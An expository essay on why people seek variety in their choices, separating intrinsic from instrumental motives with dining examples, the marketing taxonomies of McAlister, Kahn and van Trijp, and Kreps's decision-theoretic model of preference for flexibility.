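# Intrinsic and instrumental explanations of variety-seeking behaviour

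## What variety seeking is and the two reasons for it

Variety-seeking behaviour is the choice of different items, over time or within one set, by someone who could have repeated an item she prefers. For example, a shopper whose favourite yogurt is strawberry might bring home three other flavours. Marketing researchers made variety seeking a subject of its own. McAlister and Pessemier (1982), in *Variety Seeking Behavior*, organised the findings into a taxonomy, and Kahn (1995), in *Consumer Variety-Seeking Among Goods and Services*, described an "explosion of research" over the previous decade. Economists studied the related question of why people value options they may never use.

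The definition leaves the reason open. Ruth, for example, eats five evenings a week at a place that serves curry and soup. Last week she had curry on Monday, soup on Tuesday, curry on Wednesday and Thursday, and soup on Friday. Curry was available every evening, and she would keep it if she had to give up one of the two for good. She may have chosen soup because she likes a varied week, or because it gave her something else she wanted and the variety was a side effect.

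### Utility and expected utility

Decision theorists use a number called utility to describe what a person wants, with higher numbers for outcomes she likes better. Jeremy Bentham and the other classical utilitarians took utility to measure pleasure. Most decision theorists now take it to measure only preference, so giving curry a higher utility than soup just means that Ruth prefers curry.

People often have to choose before they know how things will turn out. The standard rule for such choices is to multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given the act, then add up the results. The expected utility of an act A is EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. On this theory, a rational person picks the act with the highest expected utility.

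The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If she takes it, she stays dry but has to carry it, which has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. If she leaves it at home, she gets wet if it rains, with a utility of 0, and walks dry and unburdened if it doesn't, with a utility of 10. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. Suppose the utilities are instead 4 for taking the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for the unburdened walk. The outcomes are still ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it, so she should leave it at home.

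The theory therefore needs a measure of how strongly people prefer one outcome to another, not only how they rank them. The usual way to get one is to offer people lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale of preference.

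The umbrella is also a good first example of something people value only for its results, since nobody in the example enjoys carrying it. A walker who could look out of the door before deciding would take it in the rain and leave it otherwise. With the first set of figures, she would average 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7, compared with at most 5 if she decided without looking. Being able to wait is worth 2 to her, but only because she is unsure about the weather.

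### Wanting a thing for itself

Philosophers distinguish intrinsic from instrumental value by repeatedly asking what is good about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of helping people in need. Helping them is good because their needs get met, and that may be good because it pleases them. Eventually the answer has to be that something just is good, and that thing has intrinsic value. Everything earlier in this chain of answers is good derivatively. A thing has instrumental value when its goodness derives from what it brings about, as an umbrella's does.

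Variety could be at the end of such a chain. The philosopher William Frankena came close to this view in 1973, when he included "adventure and novelty" in a list of intrinsic goods, along with knowledge, friendship and health. But novelty differs from variety. Someone who alternates curry and soup all week has some variety but eats nothing new after the second day. Frankena was also asking what is good, while the question about Ruth is only what she wants for its own sake, whether or not she is wise to want it.

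Suppose Nadia orders exactly what Ruth orders all week. Nadia's appetite is the same every evening, and considering each evening on its own, she would always rather have the curry. But she likes a week with both dishes in it, and she can give no further reason why that is good. Ruth wants both dishes because some evenings she feels like soup, and on Sunday she cannot tell which evenings those will be. If she had felt like curry all five evenings, she would have been perfectly content to eat it every time.

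In the theory, variety is part of the outcome for Nadia, so a week of three curries and two soups is worth more to her than the sum of its five dinners valued separately. For Ruth, the week is worth the sum of its dinners, each judged by how she feels that evening, and the variety is a by-product.

Nadia's variety seeking is intrinsic and Ruth's is instrumental. The marketing literature has the same division under other names. In *Variety-seeking in product choice behavior*, Van Trijp (1995) keeps the term "variety-seeking" for switching for the sake of variation itself, and calls switching for the sake of its consequences "derived varied behavior". He made the distinction partly because he was irritated that writers in his field had used one term for several phenomena and could not compare their results. He also pointed out that many of the models researchers fit to purchase histories cannot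 separate the two, because their variety parameters only distinguish repeat buying from varied buying. Fitted to last week's orders, such a model would give Ruth and Nadia the same parameter.

Ruth and Nadia chose alike, but they would choose differently in other circumstances. This makes the dispute over what preferences are less important here than it might seem. Under revealed preference theory, which is popular among economists, preferences simply are choices or dispositions to choose. Most philosophers reject that view and take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice. Suppose both women were offered a fixed schedule on Sunday of curry, soup, curry, curry, soup. Nadia could accept it and lose nothing. Ruth would want a discount, since she might get soup on an evening when she feels like curry. If Ruth somehow learned that she would feel like curry every evening next week,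 she would order five curries. Nadia has known all along that she would pick curry on any single evening, and she still orders soup twice.

### A test in three parts

Those two offers are parts of a more general test. The test is whether the diner would still choose variety if she knew her tastes, had nothing left to learn about the dishes, and could put off each choice until the last moment. Any variety that would disappear under these conditions is instrumental, because each condition removes one purpose that a mixture can serve. If she knows her tastes, she doesn't need to insure against being wrong about them. If she has nothing to learn, she has no reason to try a dish just to find out about it. If she can wait, she never has to choose before she knows what she feels like eating.

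The first condition needs careful reading. Ruth's appetite changes from day to day, so even if she knew it perfectly, she would still eat soup on the evenings when she wanted soup. She would only be following her taste, as a person with no interest in variety would. The case that matters is when she eats soup knowing that, leaving the rest of the week aside, she would rather have curry that evening.

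Passing the test is also weaker evidence than failing it, because yesterday's curry may have dulled the appetite for today's. *Diversification Bias* (Read and Loewenstein, 1995) describes this as the classical economic account of variety, in which each further unit of a good brings less benefit than the one before. After one orange, a person who prefers oranges to candy bars may get more from a first candy bar than from a second orange. Variety of this kind passes all three conditions, although the person may want only the most enjoyable thing to eat next. Van Trijp still counts it as true variety seeking, because he holds that people switch to restore the level of stimulation that suits them. The test does not settle that disagreement, but it rules out every reason that rests on uncertainty, learning or having to choose early.

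Van Trijp classes curiosity as true variety seeking, but by the test it is instrumental, because under the second condition there is nothing left to be curious about. His own observation that curiosity gets people to try a new product but is fairly easily satisfied, and that customers who came out of curiosity are hard to keep, favours the test here. Someone may enjoy finding things out for its own sake, but a mixed diet is still only her means of doing so.

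Laboratory experiments can approximately remove the need to choose variety as insurance against uncertain preferences or as a way to learn about the options. Read and Loewenstein had participants choose three snacks, either all in advance or one at a time on each occasion. Some of those choosing in advance first tasted every snack on offer, which should have made them surer of their preferences. Others received samples of everything straight after choosing, so they did not need to pick a varied set to find out what the snacks were like. The results supported neither insurance nor learning as the reason people pick more variety when they choose in advance. However, tasting removed only part of the uncertainty, because people learned what each snack was like but perhaps little about what they would want a week or two later.

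### Menu, bundle and sequence

So far "variety" has meant variety in the dishes that somebody ate. It can also mean variety in two other things, and the instrumental reasons apply to them differently.

A menu is a set of options from which a person will later choose one. On Sunday, Ruth can book a curry house, a soup bar or a place that serves both, and she books the last. Ahn and Sarver (2013) use a nearly identical example, in which a diner is unsure whether she will want salad or steak and so prefers a restaurant that offers both. In the lecture slides *Preference for Commitment*, Dean (2022) explains that the standard way to value a menu is by its best item, because the person will end up choosing that item. Adding soup to a curry menu is therefore worth nothing to a diner who knows she will order the curry.

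Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, formalized this idea in economics. Someone has a preference for flexibility if she ranks every menu at least as high as any smaller menu contained in it. She may also rank a menu with both curry and soup strictly above a menu with either alone, which the best-item rule forbids. Kreps proved that choices of this kind can be represented as those of a person who is "uncertain about future tastes". This is only an "as if" representation, since a diner who simply enjoys having a long list could rank menus in the same way. A taste for large menus also need not lead to a varied diet, because Ruth can insist on the restaurant that serves both dishes and then order curry every evening for a month.

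The second place is the bundle, several items that a person picks in advance for several occasions. Suppose that a delivery firm wants Ruth's order on Sunday for each evening of the week. She can no longer wait and see. If she orders five curries and turns out to have gone off curry, all five dinners are bad. A mixed order protects her against that, and choosing a mix so that at least part of it suits however things turn out is hedging. It has a price. As Read and Loewenstein explain the idea, the mixed bundle is unlikely to be the worst one possible, but it has almost no chance of being the best. The trade makes sense for a person who is averse to risk and unsure of her tastes, and it stops making sense once she can choose on the day. (If the firm delivers a freezer full of both dishes and she picks one each evening, she has a menu again for as long as both last.)

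Uncertainty about her mood gives a diner a reason to want a menu, and her orders then vary only because her mood does. Learning gives her a reason to vary the sequence itself, meaning the dishes in the order she eats them. Suppose that Ruth has just moved to town and has never tried this kitchen's soup. If she orders it on Tuesday, she may miss one better dinner. But if the soup turns out to be the better dish, she gains on every later evening, and she would never have found out by sticking to curry. Trying an option for the information it gives about later choices is called exploration. It is most useful at the beginning, when she knows least and has the most evenings ahead of her, and after a few bowls she has little left to learn. Exploration should therefore produce variety early and less of it later, whereas soup still appears among Nadia's orders in the second year.

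The reason for the variety matters because instrumental variety stops when it has served its purpose. Once Ruth knows the kitchen and what she feels like eating, a cook who keeps sending her soup to make her week more varied is making her dinners worse. The same cook would make a mistake with Nadia by bringing her curry every evening because it is her favourite. A canteen manager or an AI system that chooses for someone can make either mistake. Neither is easy to spot while the diner's tastes are still uncertain, because a mixed order may then be right for both women.

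## Listing the reasons that do not involve a taste for variety

McAlister (1981), in *A Dynamic Attribute Satiation Model of Variety Seeking Behavior*, gives an example from a soft-drink diary. The drinker had Coke on Monday and Tuesday, then Dr. Pepper, 7-Up, Pepsi and club soda on the following days. She had a different reason for each change, though drinking five brands in six days makes her look like someone who loves variety. Dr. Pepper was especially cheap on Wednesday. She drank 7-Up on Thursday as a change of pace. On Friday she wanted a Coke, couldn't get one and settled for Pepsi. On Saturday she needed something to mix with Scotch.

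Only one of the four switches came from a wish for variety. With Dr. Pepper at its normal price, Coke in stock and no Scotch, she would probably have drunk Coke on five days out of six. Anyone who has only the list of drinks should therefore begin by writing down every reason, other than a taste for variety, that could explain it.

### Derived and direct variation

*Variety Seeking Behavior* divides the reasons for switching into derived variation, where people switch because of something other than a wish to switch, and direct variation, where they switch for the sake of switching.

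Derived variation can come from having several needs to meet. A father who eats only strawberry yogurt and a daughter who eats only vanilla will fill the fridge with both, although neither varies what they eat. One person can also need different things in different situations, as the diary-keeper did when she poured the Scotch. The other source of derived variation is a change in what is available, such as an empty shelf. Availability matters even when it doesn't change, because shops don't stock all brands equally. Someone loyal to a brand that few shops carry will switch more often than someone equally loyal to Coke. *The Interaction Effect of Preference and Availability on Brand Switching and Market Share* therefore presents a model that separates the effect of availability from that of preference.

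Direct variation can arise within a person, as in the change of pace on Thursday, or between people. Ariely and Levav give an example of variation between people, in which one of them was hesitating between French toast and pancakes, heard a companion ask for the pancakes, and ordered the French toast.

A person's choices can also vary because she is trying things out. McAlister cites experiments from the 1960s and 1970s in which people chose repeatedly from a set of unfamiliar items, with price and situation held constant. They began by working through the items systematically, and later alternated among a few favourites. She attributes the early switching to a need for information and the later switching to a wish for variety. She adds in a footnote that another researcher, John Keon, would disagree. He argued that people switch among familiar items to refresh their memories and to reassure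 themselves that their usual choice is still the best. If he is right, even someone who knows every item well can have an instrumental reason to alternate, and years of varied choices do not prove that she likes variety.

### Kahn's three motives

Kahn's 1995 review is organised by motive. According to Zhang's summary in *Variety-Seeking Behavior in Consumption* (2022), it discusses satiation or stimulation, the external situation, and uncertainty about future preferences. A satiated person has had enough of the usual item, and a person short of stimulation wants something livelier. The external situation covers most of what happened to the diary-keeper, including the low price and the missing Coke. Uncertainty about future preferences would be Ruth's reason for a mixed order if she had to place it on Sunday.

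Kahn's list fills a gap in the 1982 division, which has no separate branch for uncertainty. But the list has no obvious place for the father and daughter with their two yogurts, since neither of them has a motive for variety. This omission matters a great deal if a researcher is working from a whole household's grocery receipts, though not if she is watching one person eat.

### Van Trijp's narrower definition

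Van Trijp excludes most of these cases from variety seeking because he reserves the term for switches made for the sake of variation itself. In his thesis, each option has a long-term value, which comes from how useful and enjoyable the product is, and a variety value, which depends on what the person had last time. The person switches when the new option has a higher total value than repeating the old one. The switch counts as variety seeking if it was due to the variety value, and as derived variation if it was due to the long-term values.

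Suppose that curry is worth 8 to a diner, soup is worth 6, and changing from curry to soup has a variety value of 3. After a curry, soup is worth 9 and she switches. She would have chosen curry again without the variety value, so this is variety seeking. Suppose the kitchen then improves its soup, so that it is worth 9 without the variety value. She would switch anyway, so the same change of dish is now derived, although she enjoys a change as much as before. The rule classifies switches, and one person can make both kinds.

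Repeat orders are ambiguous too. If soup is worth only 4, the variety value of 3 brings its total to 7, and she still orders curry. So a diner who orders curry every evening may like variety but not like this kitchen's soup enough to switch.

Van Trijp identifies three processes that give a switch its variety value. Boredom lowers the appeal of the item a person had last, which makes every alternative relatively more attractive. Attribute satiation occurs when a person tires of an attribute such as sweetness and finds every sweet item less appealing. Curiosity makes an item that the person did not have last time more attractive. Bored and satiated people have less stimulation than suits them, while curious people have slightly too much, and in each case switching brings them closer to the right level.

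The importance of each process depends on what counts as a different item. Two brands of coffee or cigarettes may be so alike that switching gives hardly any relief from the attributes a person is tired of, so Van Trijp expects boredom and curiosity to cause most of the variety seeking between such brands. With flavours of yogurt, all three processes can contribute.

His examples of derived variation include price, the situation, social norms and what he calls habit reversion. If the shop had stocked Coke on that Friday, the diary would have shown a switch from 7-Up to Coke, even though the drinker was only returning to her usual drink after a day without it. A single change of pace would then have been recorded as two switches.

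### A checklist

The table compares the three classifications. Where an author has no category for a reason, it gives the nearest one or notes the gap.

| Reason for the switch | *Variety Seeking Behavior* | Kahn | van Trijp | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several people share the purchases | Derived | No obvious place | Derived | Each person's own record consists of repeats |
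| Different occasions need different items | Derived | External situation | Derived | The same kind of occasion brings back the same item |
| Price or stock changed | Derived | External situation | Derived | Switching stops when the usual item is in stock at its usual price |
| Return to a favourite | No separate branch | No separate motive | Derived (habit reversion) | One item follows nearly every departure |
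| Passing appetite, unrelated to earlier choices | No separate branch | No obvious place | Derived | She wants soup as often after soup as after curry |
| Uncertainty about future taste | No separate branch | Uncertainty about future preference | Derived | Variety falls when she can choose each item on the day |
| Other people's choices or opinions | Direct, between people | No obvious place | Derived (norms) | Variety changes when she chooses alone and in private |
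| Curiosity | Direct, within the person | Nearest to stimulation | Variety seeking | New items attract her until she has tried them |
| Boredom or attribute satiation | Direct, within the person | Satiation | Variety seeking | The usual item loses its appeal after use and regains it after a break |
| Liking for a varied set | Direct, within the person | Nearest to stimulation | Variety seeking, but outside his three processes | She picks an item knowing she would enjoy it less at that moment |

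Ruth's choice of soup goes in the row for passing appetite, provided her appetite doesn't depend on what she ate the day before. If she wants soup mainly on evenings after curry, she belongs with the bored or satiated diners.

Nadia, in the last row, is an awkward case for van Trijp. She values variation for itself, so she meets his definition. But she isn't bored with curry, she isn't satiated with any of its attributes, and she has known this soup for years. His model uses only the previous choice, whereas she cares about the mix of meals over her week. The three processes may therefore not cover everything his definition includes.

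### Where the classifications disagree

Kahn and Van Trijp's disagreement about taste uncertainty is mostly about words. Kahn set out to explain why consumers seek variety, and not knowing what you will want later is a good explanation of a mixed order. Van Trijp wanted to reserve the term for one explanation. He would call a person's variation "derived" if she mixes her order as insurance, because she wants a delayed consequence of the mixture, namely that some of it will suit her. The two could still agree about why she ordered as she did. The difference matters when a study reports a "variety-seeking" score, because under Kahn's usage a high score might only mean that people were unsure what they would want.

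The disagreement about social motives is more fundamental. The 1982 taxonomy treats social variation as direct, while van Trijp lists normative considerations, meaning what others expect, as derived. Van Trijp's classification is better for finding out whether someone values variety. A diner who wants to differ from a companion who always orders pancakes can do so by ordering French toast every week. Novices in one study that Zhang reviews did choose a wide assortment, but they did it to look like experts.

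The need for stimulation is harder to classify. Zhang describes work by Huang and colleagues (2019), who found that sleepier consumers sought more variety because they needed arousal to stay awake. One of their studies used the change to daylight saving time, when people lose sleep, as a natural experiment on purchases by about 60,000 American households. This behaviour looks like true variety seeking on van Trijp's account, since the shoppers use variation to reach a better level of stimulation. It also passes the three-part test, because a sleepy shopper can know her tastes, have nothing to learn, choose at the last moment and still want something different.

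But she wants variety in order to stay awake. We can also ask whether another way of staying awake would remove her wish for variety. If a strong coffee would do just as well, then variety was instrumental for her. The same question applies to van Trijp's general theory. If people switch only to correct their level of stimulation, then they want the stimulation, and some of what he calls "true variety seeking" is instrumental in the sense used here.

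### Is satiation a liking for variety?

In McAlister's model, satiation can lead a person to vary their choices without any liking for variety. The model keeps an inventory of each attribute the person has consumed, such as sweetness or caffeine. Each drink adds to the inventory, which shrinks over time as the body processes the substance or the person forgets the experience. The person has an ideal level for each attribute and prefers the drink that brings the inventories closest to those levels. The loss from missing an ideal grows with the square of the distance from it.

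In McAlister's simplified example, a Coke contains 9 units of caffeine and a drinker loses half her accumulated caffeine each day. Suppose that her ideal level is 10 and that she chooses each day between a Coke and a drink with no caffeine. On the first day she has a Coke, which takes her to 9. By the second day she is down to 4.5, and she has another because it takes her to 13.5, which is closer to 10 than 4.5 is. On the third day she starts at 6.75. A Coke would take her to 15.75, which is further from 10, so she has the other drink. By the fourth day she is down to about 3.4 and has a Coke again, and from then on she alternates. Her ideal level never changes, and she places no value on variety.

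To test the model, McAlister had 36 business students report the soft drinks they consumed over 81 days and rank ten brands twice a week. She fitted the model to the first 50 days and used it to predict their choices over the last 30. It did better than a model that treated each choice as independent of earlier ones, even though she arbitrarily assumed that half of every inventory carried over for every student. This is good evidence that past drinks affect present preferences. It is weaker evidence for satiation in particular, because she did not test a model in which students simply liked a change, which would also have used their past choices and might also have beaten the independent model.

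In the simplest case, we couldn't tell these two explanations apart from any record of choices. The diner values curry at 8 and soup at 6. If eating curry yesterday lowers its value today by 3, she compares 5 with 6 and orders soup. If she instead gets a bonus of 3 from changing dishes, she compares 8 with 9 and also orders soup. Her choice depends only on the difference between the two values, which is the same in both cases. *Positioning and Pricing in a Variety Seeking Market* models variety seeking as a reduced willingness to pay for the product bought last time, which builds the satiation explanation into the definition. Zhang likewise defines variety seeking as switching to avoid the declining utility of repeated consumption. By that definition, Nadia isn't seeking variety, because her pleasure in curry never declines.

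Prices can distinguish between the two explanations when the diner is free to buy nothing. Suppose the values are in dollars and each dish costs $7. The satiated diner would pay at most $5 for curry and $6 for soup, so she buys neither. The diner who likes a change would pay up to $9 for soup, so she orders it.

Similar items can also help distinguish tiring of attributes from wanting a change of brand. McAlister compares someone who has just drunk two Pepsis, a Dr. Pepper and an RC Cola with someone who has drunk mostly 7-Up and Sprite. Neither has had a Coke, so in a model with a separate inventory for each brand, they should want one equally. If people tire of attributes, the cola drinker will want it less. For someone who just wanted a brand she had not had lately, Coke would be an equal change in either case.

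Inman's research (2001), which Zhang summarises, points towards attribute satiation. He used three years of purchases of tortilla chips and cake mixes by almost 2,000 consumers, a six-week consumption diary kept by more than 850 people, and a survey. Consumers switched flavours more than brands, which he explained by sensory-specific satiety, the tendency to tire of a particular taste. This pattern doesn't exclude a liking for variety, since someone who liked variety for itself might also prefer changes she can taste, but it is evidence against the idea that people mainly want a new brand.

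The American Marketing Association's *Marketing the Future to Improve the Present* argues that expecting a contrasting experience later affects how satiated people feel now. It compares a shopper who buys 24 strawberry yogurts with one who buys a box of the same size containing six flavours. If the argument is right, the second shopper may tire of strawberry more slowly, even while both are eating the same yogurt. McAlister's inventories depend only on past consumption, so they would miss this effect.

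Satiation also can't account for people who choose variety that they enjoy less, because a satiated person switches when the other item has become more enjoyable. Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman (1999), in *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety*, found that people looking back favoured varied sequences that included less-preferred items, although they had enjoyed these sequences less at the time.

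Satiation is best kept separate from intrinsic variety seeking, whatever the marketing literature calls it. It passes the three-part test, so in ten years' time, unlike insurance or exploration, it will still lead the diner to choose the soup after enough curry. But after a break, when her appetite for curry has recovered, she doesn't need variety for its own sake.

### Why a purchase history is not enough

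As van Trijp complained, many models fitted to purchase histories cannot separate one reason for switching from another. Researchers have long treated unexplained switching as variety seeking. McAlister describes a 1972 experiment in which Bass, Pessemier and Lehmann controlled for marketing and situation and found that people chose the soft drink they had called their favourite only about half the time. The experimenters attributed the other choices to a random component that arises from variety seeking. But that component was whatever remained after the controls, so it could also have included passing appetites or Keon's checks on the usual brand.

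Real purchase data have far fewer controls. Givon (1984), in *Variety Seeking Through Brand Switching*, built a model that gives each consumer a variety-seeking score and applied it to household purchases of 28 products. Four households could each alternate strictly between brands A and B for different reasons. In the first, a person living alone likes a change. In the second, a couple are each loyal to a different brand and take turns to shop. The third prefers A but buys B when it is on offer every other week. In the fourth, someone gets tired of A but soon wants it again. A model that uses only the purchase sequence must give all four the same score.

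Ho and Ilic (2014), in *Towards High Resolution Identification of Variety-Seeking Behavior*, quote van Trijp's strict definition, then measure variety seeking by counting the different products a customer buys in a category over a period, relative to what other customers buy. If people buy eight flavours of fruit yogurt a year on average, someone who buys three isn't a variety seeker, but someone who buys three kinds of milk might be. They tested their approach on more than 350,000 transactions. The method is practical for retailers because a typical grocery shop has several hundred product categories and only about 30 percent of people respond to online surveys. But a count doesn't show motives, and it is the same for a customer who bought A for six months and then B for six months as for one who alternated every week.

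Ho and Ilic consider several probability distributions for the counts and find that each has a plausible explanation in terms of consumer behaviour. In one of them, the geometric distribution, satiation stops people from seeking more variety, whereas in McAlister's model it makes them seek it. The count of yogurts on a receipt would be compatible with either explanation.

Purchase histories can still help rule out some reasons for a switch. If boredom is the cause, a switch should become more likely after repeated purchases of the same item, whereas a passing appetite would not have this effect. *Modeling Inertia and Variety Seeking Tendencies in Brand Choice Behavior* partly uses this by letting a household favour repetition at one time and change at another, depending on its earlier choices. Price and stock records help identify switches caused by a discount or an empty shelf. Van Trijp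 thought that the models were improving and might eventually separate true variety seeking from derived variation.

Even a complete list of reasons would miss some causes of variety. Deng and colleagues (2016), another study in Zhang's review, found that people chose a wider variety of sweets and fragrances when the items were displayed horizontally, apparently because the layout suited their eye movements, which no shopper would give as a reason. Asking people why they switched is still the most direct way to learn about motives that purchase records omit, and van Trijp's consumer panel recorded the motives for brand switches alongside the purchases.

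## Valuing a menu when future tastes are uncertain

Purchase records leave out a choice made before the purchase that also bears on why people want variety. Before Ruth ordered any dinner, she booked the restaurant that serves both curry and soup. Kreps's 1979 model covers choices of this kind. It shows what a second dish is worth to a diner who doesn't care about variety but can't tell what she will feel like eating.

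### From the booking to the dinner

On Sunday, Ruth picks a menu for Friday without knowing which of several moods she will be in by then. By Friday evening she knows her mood, and she orders the dish on the menu that she likes best in that mood. In the model, only her Sunday choice is observable, and she makes it by looking ahead to Friday.

Kreps gives a menu x the value

V(x) = Σ_{s∈S} max_{b∈x} U(b, s).

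Here b is a dish and x is the set of dishes on the menu. In this model, a state s is a taste she might have on Friday, and S is the set of all the states she considers possible. U(b, s) is the utility of dish b in state s. For each state, "max" gives the highest utility of any dish on the menu, and the sum adds these utilities over all the states.

The formula has no probabilities in it, because each U(b, s) can absorb the probability of its state. The example is easier to follow with the probabilities written out. Let p(s) be the probability of state s and u(b, s) the utility of the dish if that state occurs, so that U(b, s) = p(s) × u(b, s). Suppose that Ruth has these numbers in mind for Friday:

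| Dish | Curry mood (probability 0.6) | Soup mood (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Curry | 10 | 2 |
| Soup | 3 | 9 |

At the curry house she eats curry whatever her mood, so its menu is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. The soup bar's menu is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 9 = 5.4. At the place that serves both, she eats curry in a curry mood and soup in a soup mood, so its menu is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6.

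Adding soup to the curry menu therefore gains her 2.8. The whole gain comes from the soup mood, when she gets 9 instead of 2. That mood has probability 0.4, and 0.4 × 7 = 2.8. If she expects a soup mood with probability p, the soup is worth 7p to her. Even at one per cent it is worth 0.07, so if the two places cost the same, she would book the one with both dishes.

The gain depends on her choosing after she learns her mood. If she had to name her dish on Sunday, the longer menu would be worth only 6.8, the same as the curry house, because she would name curry. The walker gained in the same way from being able to look out of the door before deciding about her umbrella.

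The value a dish adds also depends on what is already on the menu. Suppose the kitchen makes a salad that Ruth would value at 5 in either mood. Adding it at the curry house would be worth 0.4 × (5 − 2) = 1.2, because she would order it whenever she was in a soup mood. Adding it at the place with both dishes would be worth nothing, because she wouldn't order it in either mood. A diner like Ruth values a longer menu only if it gives her a better dish for some mood she expects.

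### Five dinners fixed in advance

Suppose that Ruth has to choose all five of next week's dinners on Sunday, that every evening has the same odds as Friday, and that the value of the week is the sum of the values of its dinners. Each curry has an expected value of 6.8 and each soup 5.4. Five curries have an expected value of 34, and each soup she substitutes for a curry lowers the total by 1.4. A week of three curries and two soups has an expected value of 31.2, for example, so she orders five curries.

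Her expected total is the same whether her mood changes daily or is set on Monday for the whole week. In the second case, five curries give her a total of 50 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4, which again averages 34. If a soup mood were more likely, she would order five soups. With these utilities, no mixed order is better than both uniform orders, and at even odds she would be indifferent among all possible orders.

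So the uncertainty that makes her want both dishes on the menu gives her no reason to include both in a fixed order. She would need another reason, such as expecting to want soup on Wednesday in particular. She might also have a reason to hedge if she minded a wholly bad week so much that the utilities of the dinners no longer simply added up.

If she can choose between the two dishes each evening, the week is worth 48, and she will eat soup on two evenings out of five on average. If the chance of a soup mood were only one per cent, she would still prefer to have both dishes available, but she would eat soup about once in twenty weeks. Uncertainty about future tastes makes options valuable, but how much the meals vary depends on how often tastes change.

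### Kreps's axioms

The calculation starts from moods and probabilities and ends with a ranking of menus. Kreps worked in the opposite direction. He started with the ranking, which an observer can see, and asked what it must be like for a calculation of this kind to lie behind it. Write x ≽ y for "x is at least as good as y", x ≻ y for "x is strictly better" and x ∼ y for "x and y are equally good". There is a finite number of dishes, and his three axioms are these:

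- **Order.** She can compare any two menus, and her comparisons are consistent: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.
- **Monotonicity.** A menu is at least as good as any part of it: if x contains y, then x ≽ y. This is the preference for flexibility.
- **Redundancy.** If adding y to x gains her nothing, then adding y to a larger menu that contains x gains her nothing either: if x ∼ x ∪ y, then x ∪ z ∼ x ∪ y ∪ z for every menu z. (The sign ∪ joins two menus into one.)

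Anyone who values menus by the formula satisfies all three conditions. The formula assigns each menu a number, and these numbers put the menus in order. Adding dishes to a menu cannot lower the best utility available in any state, so monotonicity holds. If adding y to x gains nothing, then in every state something in x is at least as good as everything in y. This remains true however many other dishes are added to x, so adding y to the larger menu also gains nothing.

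Redundancy is the least familiar of the three, and it can fail. A diner may be indifferent to adding cheese to a menu that has only curry, but want it added if the menu also has crackers, because she would eat the cheese and crackers together. The formula can't represent this preference because it allows only one item per visit.

Someone who knows what she will want follows a stricter rule and values a menu only by its best item. Ruth breaks that rule when she ranks {curry, soup} above both {curry} and {soup}. If she were sure which dish she would want on Friday, she would lose nothing by booking the place that serves only that dish. Since she prefers to keep both options, she must think that either dish could turn out to be the one she wants. As before, this inference fails for a diner who simply likes long menus.

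The same booking separates Ruth from Nadia, which their orders could not do. Nadia wants soup twice a week, but she can decide on Sunday which evenings those will be. If Friday is one of them, the soup bar suits her as well as the place with both dishes, and if it isn't, the curry house does. For any single evening, the longer menu is only as good to her as the better of the short ones. (If she had to book one restaurant for the whole week, she would want both dishes on the menu, as Ruth does, so the test works only one evening at a time.)

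### How the states come out of the ranking

Kreps proved that for any ranking of menus that satisfies the three axioms, there is a set of states S and a utility U(b, s) for every dish in every state such that V(x) puts the menus in the same order.

With two dishes, we can see how Ruth's ranking of menus supplies the states without our asking about her moods. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique (2022), in *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers; Representations and Applications*, describe the tool that this literature relies on, an operation that expands each menu to include everything it makes redundant. Ruth's curry menu does not make soup redundant, so it stays as it is. This suggests a soup mood, a state in which soup satisfies her and curry does not. Her soup menu does not make curry redundant either, which suggests a curry mood. If satisfaction counts for 3 in the curry mood and 2 in the soup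 mood, the curry menu is worth 3, the soup menu 2 and the menu with both 5, which matches Ruth's ranking.

This is only an "as if" result, so it doesn't follow that Ruth thinks in terms of moods. The best utilities don't have to be added up, either. Kreps also considered combining them by any rule that gives a higher value whenever one of them rises, and this more general formula describes exactly the same rankings as the sum.

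The decision-maker's states need not be moods either. A physician who wants two treatments available may know her own aims perfectly and be unsure only what is wrong with the patient. Her ranking of menus would look the same as if she were uncertain about her tastes, because in both cases she expects to learn something that will change which option she wants.

Kreps (1992), in *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies*, reinterpreted his model as describing a person who cannot list what might happen. A diner who books months ahead, for example, may know that something could change what she wants to eat without knowing what. Standard decision theory assumes she can list every possible event. Kreps's model requires only a list of her possible preferences, and she doesn't need to know whether a heatwave or a toothache would cause the change. Nehring (1999), in *Preference for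 Flexibility in a Savage Framework*, likewise treats uncertainty about future preferences as reflecting people's awareness that unforeseen contingencies may arise. It is debatable whether these contingencies are strictly unforeseen, since the person seems to have foreseen every preference they could produce.

### A coin toss on the menu

The same ranking can often support several quite different sets of states. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, show this with a person who ranks menus drawn from three items purely by length. Put in terms of dinner, here are two accounts of her possible tastes, with three moods in each:

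| Dish | First account (moods 1, 2, 3) | Second account (moods 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Curry | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Soup | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Salad | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

On the first account, a menu with one dish is worth 4, any two dishes are worth 5 and all three are worth 6. On the second, the values are 3, 5 and 6. Both accounts rank the menus in the same order, with longer menus above shorter ones, so choices between ordinary menus cannot show which account is right. Yet the accounts have no mood in common, because on the first she always has one favourite and is indifferent between the other two dishes, while on the second she is never indifferent between any two.

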